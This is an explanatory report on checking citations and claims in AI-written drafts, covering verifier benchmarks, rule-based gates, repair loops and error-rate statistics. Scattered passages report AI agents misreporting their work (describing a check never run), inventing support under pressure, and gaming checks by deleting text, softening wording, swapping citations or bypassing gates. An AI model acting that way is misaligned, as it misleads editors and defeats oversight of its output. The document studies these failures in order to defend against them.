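Legal citations show which errors a program can settle by looking something up. Liu and colleagues, at Princeton, built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts and tested AI systems on 390 of them. A thousand of the 1,300 were excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 were language models' statements of what a court had decided. The errors are of five kinds, and the last column gives the share that an agent running on GPT-5 found:

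| Error | Example | What settles it | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | An impossible volume and page number | Database lookup | Over 80% |
| Wrong case name | *Boone v. Vinson* at the address of *Cinel v. Connick* | Database lookup | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 for page 514 | The opinion, with its page numbers | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | "exclusions" for "carve-outs" | The opinion and a string search | 95.2% |
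| Misrepresentation | "Any private policies" for "These rules" | The opinion and a judgement of meaning | 83.2% |

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, separate the errors in the first two rows from the other three, which can't be detected without access to the opinion. In their tests, GPT-5 found 58.2% of all the errors without tools and 84.4% when it could search for opinions and read them.

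The 83.2% for misrepresentation may be inflated by easy cases. Of the 300 statements by language models, 258 were wrong, and the models had produced them from little more than a case's citation. An invented ruling is probably easier to reject than a claim that leaves out the source's "up to".

The agent also raised many false alarms, and only 40.8% of its "faulty" verdicts were right. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was right in 76.1% of its "faulty" verdicts but found only 62.8% of the errors. In a text with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false. Some false alarms came from gaps in the free database the agents searched, which lacked 132 of the correct citations. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% of those 132, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. A closed source list with stored text removes this cause of false alarms.

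### A model and a program on the same claims

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, with their deterministic checker, which matches the words around a number with the label on a stored result. They gave the model and their human annotators the text around each number and the three best-matching results from the agent's files. The table covers 129 hand-labelled numbers not used to tune any method, of which 94 were traceable to the right result.

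| What accepted the claim | Claims accepted | Traceable among them | Share of traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Both | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Of all 211 labelled claims, including those from development, 53 were untraceable. The model accepted 19 of these, and the checker accepted 7. All 19 were real numbers from the wrong source, and the model accepted none of the six numbers that had no source. The difference between the model and the checker is partly because the model accepted about twice as many claims overall. About 11% of the model's "supported" verdicts were wrong, compared with 8% of the checker's.

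In the smaller sample, the model rejected five of the six claims that the checker had wrongly accepted, and none of those the checker had rightly accepted. This is good evidence for using both methods to check numbers, at least in papers like these. That evidence doesn't apply to the grant claim, because no program has a comparable test for a paraphrase.

When the checker did not certify a number, the model's "traceable" verdict was right 80% of the time. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore suggest having the checker certify what it can, then having a model sort the remaining numbers for people to review.

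### Why verifiers disagree

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic verifiers on the same answers from research agents. The share of citations counted as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on the verifier. They also tested the verifiers on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled:

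| Verifier | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore-3B accepted nearly half of the unsupported claims, while DeBERTa-NLI rejected three-quarters of the supported ones. Most of these verifiers are small or old models. Three of them produce a continuous score, and each scored a supported claim above an unsupported one 87% to 90% of the time. They differed mainly in how high a score they required to accept a claim. Even so, they flagged different claims in the agents' answers. Their agreement was only 0.27 to 0.30, where 1 means that two verifiers flag exactly the same claims.

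Goo and colleagues set the threshold from human labels instead of accepting a verifier's own. They collect n claims that people have labelled unsupported, sort the verifier's scores for them from lowest to highest, and take the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of unsupported claims that the editor is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 39 labelled claims and α = 0.1, k is 36, so the verifier flags every claim that scores no higher than the 36th. A new unsupported claim is equally likely to take any of the 40 possible positions among the labelled ones. It therefore has at least a 36 in 40 chance, or 90%, of receiving a flag.

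The guarantee holds only if the new claims resemble the labelled ones. If the labelled claims are crude inventions but the draft's errors come from leaving out qualifiers, the verifier will miss more than 10% of them. The guarantee also sets no limit on false alarms, so a weak verifier could meet it by flagging most of the article.

A more expensive model isn't clearly better at judging support. Leung and colleagues tested eight models, all now at least a generation old, on 624 pairs of claims and citations, most with planted errors. The models scored between 65 and 75 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall for "supported" verdicts, and their margins of error overlapped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest and GPT-OSS-120B lowest, but Opus cost about 50 times as much per decision.

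Models are better at detecting that a claim has a problem than at identifying the problem. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system for legal answers in which a model gives each claim one of four verdicts. The model and law-trained annotators frequently agreed that a claim lacked full support, but they chose the same verdict only 45.8% of the time. Of the 35 claims that the model labeled miscited, the annotators agreed on 15. An editor should treat such a label as a reason to read the passage, not as a reliable account of what is wrong with the claim.

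### Consistent judges and missing evidence

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. The official judge of the agents' research papers, GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper four times, and all four verdicts agreed on 90% of the criteria. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers by the same criteria, Opus passed 12, while Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Opus passed seven and Astra passed one.

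The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because the second judge also ran in different software with different access to files. Compared with Astra, Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents from its own maker, Anthropic. The share of criteria it failed them on was 8.6 percentage points lower than Astra's, while the gap was 2.2 points for OpenAI's agents and 3.8 for the open-weight ones. That could be favouritism, but in a sample this small it could also be chance. Nobody settled the disputed verdicts by hand, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

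A judge can also fail because it doesn't compare the text with the evidence. In a case Fei and colleagues published in August 2026, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two historical texts on heredity and environment. Its report described a robustness check that catalogued 30 statements in one text and 14 in the other, but the agent had never made this catalogue. Its code contained only 10 features for one text and 11 for the other, which the agent had scored itself. The report also said the agent had coded both texts in full, although the pages it fetched were cut off. A model grader gave the work full marks on every dimension. Fei and colleagues point out that this grader never checks a report against the code.

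They also measured how much seeing the evidence helps a judge. Claude Opus 5 looked for failures in 50 runs that experts had labelled. When it read only the transcript in a single call, it found 63.5% of the failures, and 70.2% of its flags were right. When it worked as an agent with the code, logs and data, it found 80.7%, and 85.4% of its flags were right. The agent version also followed more detailed instructions, so access to files may explain only part of the gain.

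For an article, the equivalent evidence is the stored text. A judge given only the Dunmere draft would have no evidence against the claim that the grant paid half of every household's costs.

### Whether a model should check a model

One view is that a language model should never check another's output. The verdict can change with the choice of judge model or, as Kaliutau found, with the wording of the surrounding prose. A deterministic checker shows the record and the score behind each decision, while a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its verdict. Leung and colleagues add that training a model on a judge's verdicts reinforces the judge's bias. Something similar could happen without training if an agent kept rewording a sentence until the judge accepted it.

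The opposing view is that rules alone miss the most common fault, unsupported claims. Onweller and colleagues found far more unsupported claims than broken links, and Wiki Education found far more articles with unsupported claims than with invented sources. A person could check every claim instead, but that is a lot of work in a long document, and the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

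The objections to model judges are strongest when a model can accept a claim without review, because nobody sees its mistakes. They are much weaker when the model only flags claims for a person to read, since a false alarm then takes only a minute or so to dismiss. A model that finds four-fifths of the misrepresentations is useful as a second check even if many of its flags are wrong.

Adding more models doesn't remove the need for a person. Onweller and colleagues suggest using several judges, or combining judges with rules. Goo and colleagues object that without a human reference, a majority vote can't show whether the majority is right. The results on numbers favour combining a model with rules, because the two had different weaknesses.

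### Dividing the work

| Who or what | Task | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Check identifiers, quotations, numbers and located passages, and mark changed limits, negations and strong words | Return a claim that has no listed source or no located passage |
| Model | Compare each remaining claim with its passage and the text around it, and name any words without support | Put the doubtful claims first |
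| Person | Read the claims beside their passages, with the marked words visible | Decide whether the source supports the claim |

The model should receive the claim and the stored text, but not the writing agent's explanation of why they match. Using a model from a different maker is a sensible precaution, although the evidence of favouritism is weak.

Before the model runs on the Dunmere draft, the rules return the claims with the invented source (a), the chimeric reference (b) and the altered quotation (c), along with the claim that has no citation (f). They also flag the satisfaction figure (d), because "homeowners" fits 58% better than 41%. The model should then report partial support for the grant claim and full support for the electricity claim. The editor reads both, because the article is short and the model could be wrong about either. In a long report, the editor could read every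 flagged claim and a random sample of the rest.

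## Blocking, repairing and accepting a draft

A gate is a program that runs the checks on a finished draft and stops anyone from accepting it until they pass. It returns pass or fail. If the draft fails, it lists each fault with its place, such as "line 4: S7 is not on the source list". Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, describe such a gate for reports by research agents. It ends with exit code 0 to approve a report or 2 to block it, and gives the file and line of each fault. (An exit code is the number a program returns to the software that started it.)

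*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which sets out rules for checking agents' work, allows a gate to return "cannot tell" only when someone has started it wrongly or its own files are missing or unreadable. If the stored text of S3 has disappeared, the gate returns "cannot tell" and a person has to restore the text. An empty or garbled draft fails, because producing it was the agent's job.

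### The order of checks

The cheapest and most certain checks should run first. They remove faults before anyone spends money on a model or time on reading. Later checks also depend on them, since nobody can judge whether source S7 supports a claim if there is no S7.

| Order | What the gate checks | What happens if it finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The source list is complete and its hashes match | The run stops and a person repairs the list |
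| 2 | The draft has text under every required heading | Block |
| 3 | Identifiers are on the list and printed details match the record | Block |
| 4 | Every claim has a citation and a located passage | Block |
| 5 | Quotations are in the stored text | Block, or a person decides if the quotation is very short or has brackets |
| 6 | Numbers are in the source or follow from it | Block if the number is missing; a person decides if its context doesn't fit |
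| 7 | Limits, negations and strong words match the passage | Warn |
| 8 | A model finds that the passage supports the claim | A person decides |

A block returns the draft to the agent. A warning stays in the report but doesn't by itself stop the draft. When a claim goes to a person, the draft waits for that person's decision.

The gate should finish all the rule-based checks and list the faults they find together. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) recommends this batching for code, because rerunning ordinary programs takes little compute, while every repair requires the model to rewrite something. The model-based check can wait until no blocking faults remain.

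Only checks that are almost always right should block a draft. Yang and colleagues tested their gate on 16 project folders, and its number check wrongly blocked two of the nine sound ones. In one, the report said a result was 1.4598 percentage points "below" another, while the log recorded the difference as −1.4598. In the other, the report gave a range that the agent had correctly calculated from logged counts but hadn't logged. The checks on the agents' code blocked no sound folders. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend blocking on the code checks and passing the number flags to a model as evidence. Nine folders is a small sample, but an ordinary article could easily trigger either false alarm.

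*Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a system that writes research papers inside Claude Code. An invalid identifier stops the paper, but a temporary network error only produces a warning. If the evidence needed for a check is missing, the gate fails the paper rather than asking a model to guess.

A model's approval should never cancel a block. If a draft must pass both the rules and the model, the gate accepts only drafts that the rules alone would accept. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that adding the model can therefore make the gate reject more sound drafts, but can't make it accept more faulty ones.

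The gate must also look for faults outside its list. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' gates was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it passed the fictional *Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100*. Its search pattern was built from a file of known law reports that didn't include F.3d, so it didn't detect the citation at all. A Dunmere gate that searched only for S1 to S5 would also miss S7. It should search for any S followed by a number, then compare the results with the list.

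### Where the gate can run

Claude Code can run a user's program, called a hook, at fixed points in its work. According to Anthropic, some hooks run on every tool call and others once per turn. The Stop hook, which runs when the agent is about to finish, is the best place for a gate because a half-written draft would fail many of the checks. If the hook blocks, the agent keeps working and can use the list of faults to repair the draft. The hook can check a flag, `stop_hook_active`, to avoid keeping the agent running indefinitely.

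Crosley warns in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook blocks an action when it returns exit code 2, but not when it returns exit code 1, the usual sign of failure. Many checking programs return 1 when they find faults, so connecting one directly to a hook could let every faulty draft through. A short script can change the 1 to a 2.

A commit check runs when someone records a new version of the draft in a repository, so it also covers edits people make after the agent has finished. However, Git, the most common version-control software, lets users skip checks on their own machines, and an agent with command-line access can skip them too.

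The publishing step is the safest place for the final decision, because it can run on a server where the agent has no write access. The same program can run in all three places. The hook gives the agent quick feedback, but only the result at publication should determine whether the draft is accepted.

### sciwrite-lint

*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) presents a free program that checks scientific manuscripts on the writer's own computer. Three of its 23 checks use only fixed rules, for example to find a citation with no bibliography entry. The others use databases and small language models to look for faults such as retracted sources, numbers that contradict a table and claims that the cited paper doesn't support.

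The program runs its text checks while it looks up the references. It then downloads the cited papers it can find and checks the claims against them near the end. For a paper with 50 references, the first run needs about 800 model calls and takes up to 30 minutes. Later runs reuse saved results and take a few minutes or less, so it is practical to check the draft repeatedly during repair.

The tool provides results as text for people and as structured data for agents. It lists its own problems, such as an unavailable model, separately. Otherwise, an agent might rewrite a correct sentence when the real fault was a failed connection.

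sciwrite-lint found 67 of 68 planted errors, but these were broken citations and cross-references, the easiest faults for a program to find. Claude Sonnet then reviewed 379 of its findings on real papers and judged 60% to be false alarms, 14% correct and the rest uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from searching databases for references without identifiers, and Samsonau has since replaced that search method. Findings of this kind are better as warnings than as blocks.

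### The Dunmere draft

These are the gate's results for the eight claims in the Dunmere draft, with the action that follows each:

| Claim | Check that decides | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Heating bills fell by a third, S7 | Source list | Block: S7 is not on the list | Delete the claim, or ask a person to approve a source |
| (b) 640 survey replies, S3 | Printed details | Block: author and title differ from the record | Print the details from the record |
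| (c) Petrie's "within a year", S2 | Quotation search | Block: the words are not in S2 | Quote her actual sentence |
| (d) 41% of homeowners satisfied, S3 | Context of the number | Person: 58% fits "homeowners" better | Change "homeowners" to "tenants" |
| (e) Half of every household's costs, S4 | Limits and strong words, then the model | Person: "up to" is missing and "every" is new | Write "up to half of a household's installation costs" |
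| (f) 23% of homes, no source | Missing citation | Block: no source | Delete the claim |
| (g) 312 heat pumps, S1 | All | Pass | Keep |
| (h) Electricity stayed on, S5 | Negations and strong words, then the model | Warn: "no" is missing and "all" is new | Keep after the editor has read it |

The draft fails on its first run. The agent repairs the four blocked claims, and the gate runs again. The editor then decides on the satisfaction figure and the grant, and reads the warning about the electricity.

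If an editor overrules a flag, the gate needs a record of that decision, or it will raise the same flag on the next run. VeriLoop's record of claims requires a name and a written reason before anyone can bypass a failed check. Users enter the name themselves, so an agent could enter one too. For an article, it would be safer to keep these exceptions somewhere the agent can't edit, and to tie each one to the exact sentence so that it no longer applies if the sentence changes.

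### Repairing links with urlhealth

Rao and colleagues tested whether their tool urlhealth, which finds dead and invented web addresses, lets models repair their own citations. They gave 435 questions to three models from 2025, which could call the tool repeatedly and change their answers. The table compares the failure rates in the paper's text with the sum of dead and likely invented addresses in the paper's results table.

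| Model | Failed before (text) | Failed after (text) | Dead or likely invented after (results table) | Undecided after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The figures in the text conflict with those in the results table. For GPT-5.1, the table lists 0.6% of addresses as dead and another 1.8% as likely invented. The paper defines both as failures, so the 0.6% in the text seems to leave out the invented ones. The figures for the other two models don't match either. The table may include addresses that a model proposed and later dropped. That could explain why two of its totals are higher than those in the text, but it wouldn't easily explain why Claude's is lower.

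The improvement is large on either reading. Even if GPT-5.1's final failure rate was 2.4%, it fell by 85%. The claim that all three models ended below 1% is less certain, though most of the undecided addresses probably belong to working sites, as in the earlier browser test.

GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the addresses still failed.

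The experiment measured only whether the links worked, not whether the pages supported the claims. A model can fix a dead link by finding the right page, citing any page that loads, or dropping the citation. GPT-5.1 proposed 11.1 addresses per question in this test, compared with 46.4 in the larger test without the tool. Part of the improvement could therefore come from citing less, although the two tests may have collected addresses differently.

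### Good and bad repairs

A repair can satisfy a check without making the text true. The Dunmere draft offers several opportunities:

| Fault | Repair that only satisfies a check | Repair that makes the text true |
|---|---|---|
| Heating bills cite S7 | Cite S4 instead | Delete the claim, or find a source on bills |
| 23% of homes has no source | "Heat pumps now warm many of the town's homes." | Delete the claim |
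| Petrie's words are not in S2 | Remove the quotation marks | "The pumps paid off faster than we planned." |
| 41% is the tenants' figure | "41% of residents were satisfied." | "41% of tenants were satisfied." |
| The grant claim drops "up to" | "The grant may have paid half of every household's costs." | "The grant pays up to half of a household's installation costs." |

Changing S7 to S4 satisfies the identifier check, but S4 doesn't mention heating bills. The gate can still catch the wrong citation by requiring a passage from S4 that contains "a third".

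Removing the citation leaves an uncited figure, which the gate also catches. But if the agent removes the figure too and writes "Heat pumps cut heating bills considerably", the sentence passes a rule that covers only uncited numbers and names. It fails the stricter rule that every sentence needs a source or a mark.

Vaguer wording can also get a false claim past the number check. If the draft says "41% of residents" instead of "41% of homeowners", neither figure fits better than the other, so the claim passes. It is still false. If 41% of tenants and 58% of homeowners were satisfied, the overall share must be above 41%.

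Qian and colleagues distinguish narrowing a claim from softening it. Adding "may have" to the grant claim makes it sound more cautious, but it still refers to half of every household's costs. Restoring "up to" and "installation" narrows the claim itself. In their system, the model narrows a partly supported claim or looks for more evidence, and removes a contradicted claim or reports it as a limitation. It returns any claim it can't settle to the author. It also corrects a claim everywhere it appears, which in an article would include the headline and the summary.

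### Safeguards during repair

Like the source list, the gate must be read-only for the agent that writes the draft. Bhardwaj and colleagues also withhold the agent's account of its own work from the gate, so a persuasive explanation can't affect whether the draft passes.

The gate should check the whole draft again after each repair. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) describes a web accessibility repair system that accepts a repair only if the total number of faults falls and no new kind of fault appears. Otherwise it restores the earlier version. This is a good rule for articles too, but only if the gate runs every check. If it rechecked only the identifiers, replacing S7 with S4 would count as progress.

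The number of attempts also needs a limit. The web system allows three attempts per page, and the literature survey agent in *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) allows six per paragraph. A gate can stop earlier if nothing improves. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, the limit was ten attempts, but a loop that made no progress stopped after three.

A limit on repair attempts matters most when a model judges the draft, because each new wording is another chance for a mistake. If a model wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported wordings and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 27% after three attempts and 77% after 14. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* avoids this by keeping model reviews out of the repair loop and sending their findings to a person.

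When it reaches the limit, the survey-writing agent may keep its latest version of a paragraph if the remaining faults aren't fatal. That is reasonable for a formatting fault, but not for an unsupported claim. If the rules still block a claim, the agent should delete it by default, which shortens the article but doesn't add a false statement. An agent that must keep the claim may invent support for it, as GPT-4o mini did when Jha and colleagues told it that the editor wouldn't accept gaps. If only a model flags the claim, a person should decide, because the model may be wrong.

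An agent can cheat the gate by deleting text. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a gate for financial records that checked whether debits equalled credits and every transaction had a category. An empty file passed. They found 47 gates with this kind of weakness in their own published collection. An article with no claims would likewise contain no false ones, so the gate requires text under every heading. The minimum length should be low, because a high one would encourage padding.

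The editor should also see a list of everything the agent deleted. If the agent removed the homeowners' 58% and kept the tenants' 41%, every remaining claim could pass the checks while the article made satisfaction look lower than it is.

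## Measuring how well the checks work

An editor who sees only a check's flags can't tell how many faults it misses. Measuring this requires drafts with known faults, real claims that people have labelled, or preferably both. In this section, recall is the share of faulty claims that a check flags, and precision is the share of the claims it flags that are faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that it flags.

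### Planting faults in sound drafts

The test starts with articles in which a person has confirmed every claim. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a good design for scientific papers. Each paper has one clean copy, where any flag is a false alarm, and three altered copies. Each altered copy contains four errors, including one in a citation and one in a number. Each kind of error appears in all three copies, once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. The errors are spread over three copies because a paper with all twelve would be unlike a typical one.

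For the corrected Dunmere article, the planted faults could look like this:

| Fault | Easy to catch | Hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | S7 cited alone | S7 hidden in the range S5–S8 |
| Chimeric reference | S3 with Moxon's name and an invented title | S3 with Moxon's name and the right title |
| Altered quotation | "paid for themselves within a year" | "The pumps paid off faster than they planned." |
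| Misattributed number | 41% of homeowners were satisfied. | 41% of owner-occupiers were satisfied. |
| Unsupported claim | The grant pays all of a household's installation costs. | The grant pays half of a household's installation costs. |
| Uncited claim | Heat pumps now warm 23% of the town's homes. | Most households save money with a heat pump. |

Each kind of fault needs its own score, because an overall score depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a check catches every invented source but only 10% of unsupported claims. Its overall recall is 55% in a draft with equal numbers of each, but 18% in a draft with ten unsupported claims for every invented source.

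High scores on planted faults may not carry over to real ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions from databases and withholds answers that fail its checks. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 times each. The system withheld all 240 answers with errors that its deterministic checks covered, such as a wrong number, and 70% to 90% of each kind that depended on a model's judgement. But it had also withheld at least a third of the same answers when they were still correct. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself.

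### Labelling real claims

People have to judge the flags on real drafts to find out how often they are right, because planted faults don't show this. *To Err Is Human* (2025) had people judge 316 flags in 60 published papers, but it used planted faults to estimate recall. To estimate recall on real faults, people must also label some of the claims that the check passed.

Suppose a check flags 50 of 1,000 claims, and 30 of the flags are right. A person then labels 100 claims chosen at random from the other 950 and finds two faults. That suggests the check missed about 19 faults in all, so its recall is about 30/49, or 61%.

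The labellers shouldn't see the check's verdicts, which could sway them. Two people should label the same claims separately, since labels can be wrong. *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for citation checkers, reports that 27 of its "fake" references turned out to be real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them as fake, and those false alarms would have counted as successes before the labels were corrected. Venkat and Anjali used a language model to label their answers. When they rebuilt this labeller and ran it on the same answers, the share it judged correct rose from about 73% to 83%.

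The rules must also stay fixed during the test. Anyone who adjusts a threshold after seeing the results needs new claims to test it on. In Venkat and Anjali's first set of questions, only 6.5% of answers based on an empty search result were right, so an empty result looked like an excellent warning sign. They wrote down a prediction, froze the code and recorded its hash before trying a second set. In the second set, 73.0% of such answers were right, so the prediction failed.

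The results of a model-based check depend partly on its prompt. In *HALLMARK*, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Results can also change when the prompt stays the same, because the company that hosts the model may change the model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the benchmark's sound references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

### Why rare faults produce mostly false alarms

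Suppose an article has 200 citations, 10 of them faulty, and a check catches 90% of faulty citations and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones. It catches 9 of the 10 faulty citations and flags about 6 of the 190 sound ones, so about 9 of its 15 flags are correct.

Now suppose the same check runs on 10,000 citations, of which 0.144% are faulty. It catches about 13 of the 14 faulty ones, but 3% of the rest is about 300. Only about 13 of its 313 flags are right. The check is no worse than before, but faults are much rarer. In general,

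precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, meaning the share of citations that are faulty. With a recall of 90%, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Precision with 3% false alarms | Precision with 0.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.144% | 4% | 30% |
| 1% | 23% | 75% |
| 5% | 61% | 94% |
| 40% | 95% | 99.5% |

The last row is typical of unsupported claims in research agents' reports. A check for these claims can be useful even with some false alarms, but a check for invented sources must have very few, because invented sources are much rarer.

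The filter in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, performed much like the check in the example. Of 264 citations that a model had extracted from court judgments, 31 were invented. The filter removed 29 of these and 7 of the 233 valid ones, so 81% of the citations it removed were invented. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.144%, that share would fall to about 4%.

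*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews that contained 20 hallucinations. One detector caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so 93% of its flags were false. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 with only three or four false alarms, which shows that accepting slightly lower recall can greatly reduce the number of reviews people have to check.

A test set with many bad references hides this problem. In the comparison by Badalova and Mayr, almost a third of the references were bad, and 47% of RefChecker's flags were right. If only 0.144% of 10,000 references were bad, RefChecker would raise nearly 5,100 flags at the same recall and false-alarm rate, and 14 of them would be right.

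Checking identifiers against a closed list largely avoids the problem. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) tested a program that collects the requirement numbers cited in AI-written code and reports any that are not in the specification. The program caught 86% of the hallucinations in one model's code and 88% in another's, with no false alarms. If a check never flags a sound citation, all its flags are correct, even when faults are rare.

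### The audit that withdrew its own result

The base rate of 0.144% comes from an audit that first reported a rate more than 100 times higher. The audit, *The 17% Gap* (İlter, January 2026), covered 5,514 citations from 50 surveys of AI research. A program failed to match 939 of them (17.0%) to any real work, and the paper called these "phantoms". It argued that the true rate was probably higher, predicted that citations would decay over generations of surveys, and ranked the 15 papers with the highest rates in a chart.

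A question about the paper prompted İlter to recheck the results. The program had read the references from PDFs, where spaces often disappear. If the space after a DOI was missing, the program included the following words in the identifier, which then didn't resolve. Of the 154 citations with supposedly hallucinated identifiers, 116 had extra text attached to the identifier and 33 had an identifier that was cut short. These were labelled "confirmed hallucination" in the data.

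The corrected version traces all 939 phantoms to the papers' source files:

| What the "phantom" was | Number |
|---|---|
| A real work that a program could verify | 652 |
| A real work with wrong details, a source such as a web page, or a reference not checked | 42 |
| A reference reviewed by hand and not judged fabricated | 37 |
| No reference at all, probably a piece of a table, caption or broken line | 208 |

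The program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained about a third of all the references. Working from the source files, İlter found 9,012 references and judged 13 of them (0.144%, 95% confidence interval 0.084% to 0.247%) fabricated or probably fabricated. The original program had flagged none of the 13, so its precision and recall for fabricated references were both zero. Nine of the 13 were in papers it had failed to read.

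The new program was better but still needed human review. Its first pass flagged 49 references, including only 5 of the 13. İlter found the others by reviewing a wider group, including references with a familiar title but different authors. İlter judged most references from the record the program had found and from knowledge of the literature, without a separate search, and nobody else checked the verdicts. The count of 13 could therefore change slightly, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by enough to restore the 17%.

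Every accusation of inventing a reference based on the first version would have been wrong. *HALLMARK* describes a flag as an accusation against a named author, and the consequences can be serious. ACL, a language technology conference, rejected submissions with nonexistent references and found more such references in over 100 papers it had already accepted.

ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, checked references with a tool that had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to real papers whose titles had been translated into English. So at least three people reviewed every paper with flagged references before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal.

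An editor with one suspicious reference can follow the same principle. The editor should read the reference in the original document, search for the work by hand and ask the author for a copy. Until then, the editor can accurately say "no record found", but calling the reference "invented" would be a guess. Li and colleagues point out that even a confirmed error doesn't prove misconduct.

### CiteAudit and the problem of made-up fakes

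Few collections of confirmed fake references are large, so researchers often make their own. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, assembled 6,475 real citations and 2,967 fake ones. They made 2,500 of the fakes by editing real references:

- In 1,000, they replaced a technical term in the title, paraphrased the title or had a model write a new one on the same topic.
- In another 1,000, they added, removed or altered authors, or invented the whole list.
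- In 500, they changed the venue, year or identifier.

The other 467 came from real manuscripts and include real works cited with wrong details. At least two of the researchers reviewed each citation, and they dropped any they couldn't agree on. This makes the labels more reliable but probably removes some of the hardest cases.

| Tool | Made-up fakes caught | Sound citations flagged in that set | Real-world fakes caught | Sound citations flagged in that set |
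|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own tool | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.0% | 26.2% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 50.6% | 38.2% | 50.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 10.6% |

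GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 sound citations in the made-up set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set. An editor who saw only the first result might trust the tool without review. The made-up set takes its sound citations from clean bibliographic records, while citations in manuscripts have abbreviations, missing fields and other flaws. This may explain the change for GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged a smaller share of sound citations in the real-world set than in the made-up one.

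Shi and colleagues argue that their made-up fakes resemble real ones because GPTZero caught 72.4% of both, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.994). But one tool's recall is weak evidence of resemblance, and Mixtral caught 67.0% of the made-up fakes and only 20.3% of the real ones. Six of the 16 pairs of rates in the table also agree to within 0.05 percentage points, which is surprisingly close because chance alone would typically separate independent samples of this size by about one or two points. The test is worth repeating independently before relying on the exact figures.

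Fake citations created for testing can be harder to catch than those that occur in practice because they often have only one wrong field. In *HALLMARK*, 79% of the fakes that occurred in practice had several wrong fields, compared with 13% of those made by editing. The benchmark's own rule-based tool caught every fake with several wrong fields but only 75% of those with one.

Planted faults can also be easier to catch than real ones. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the edited references in *HALLMARK* but only 66% of those that a language model had written. A tool's designers may also plant the same kinds of fault that they built it to catch. Collections of real fabrications have a different bias, because they contain only those that someone has already caught. A good test uses both planted and real faults and reports the results separately.

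### Reading small samples

If a person checks 100 claims and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 3%. With a fault rate of p, the chance that 100 random claims are all sound is (1 − p)^100. At p = 3%, this is just under 5%, so a higher rate would make the clean result unlikely. A quick approximation for n claims without a fault is 3/n:

| Claims checked, no faults found | Fault rate that is still plausible |
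|---|---|
| 20 | Up to 14% |
| 100 | Up to 3% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |
| 1,000 | Up to 0.3% |

Ruling out a rate as high as 0.144% would take about 2,080 sound citations in a row. For 100 claims, the Wilson interval that İlter uses gives an upper limit of 3.7% instead of 3%, mainly because it allows for error in both directions.

The same reasoning applies to recall. A check that catches all 8 planted faults of one kind could have a true recall of only 69%. If it catches all 60 of 60, as Venkat and Anjali's deterministic checks did, its recall for that kind of fault is probably at least 95%.

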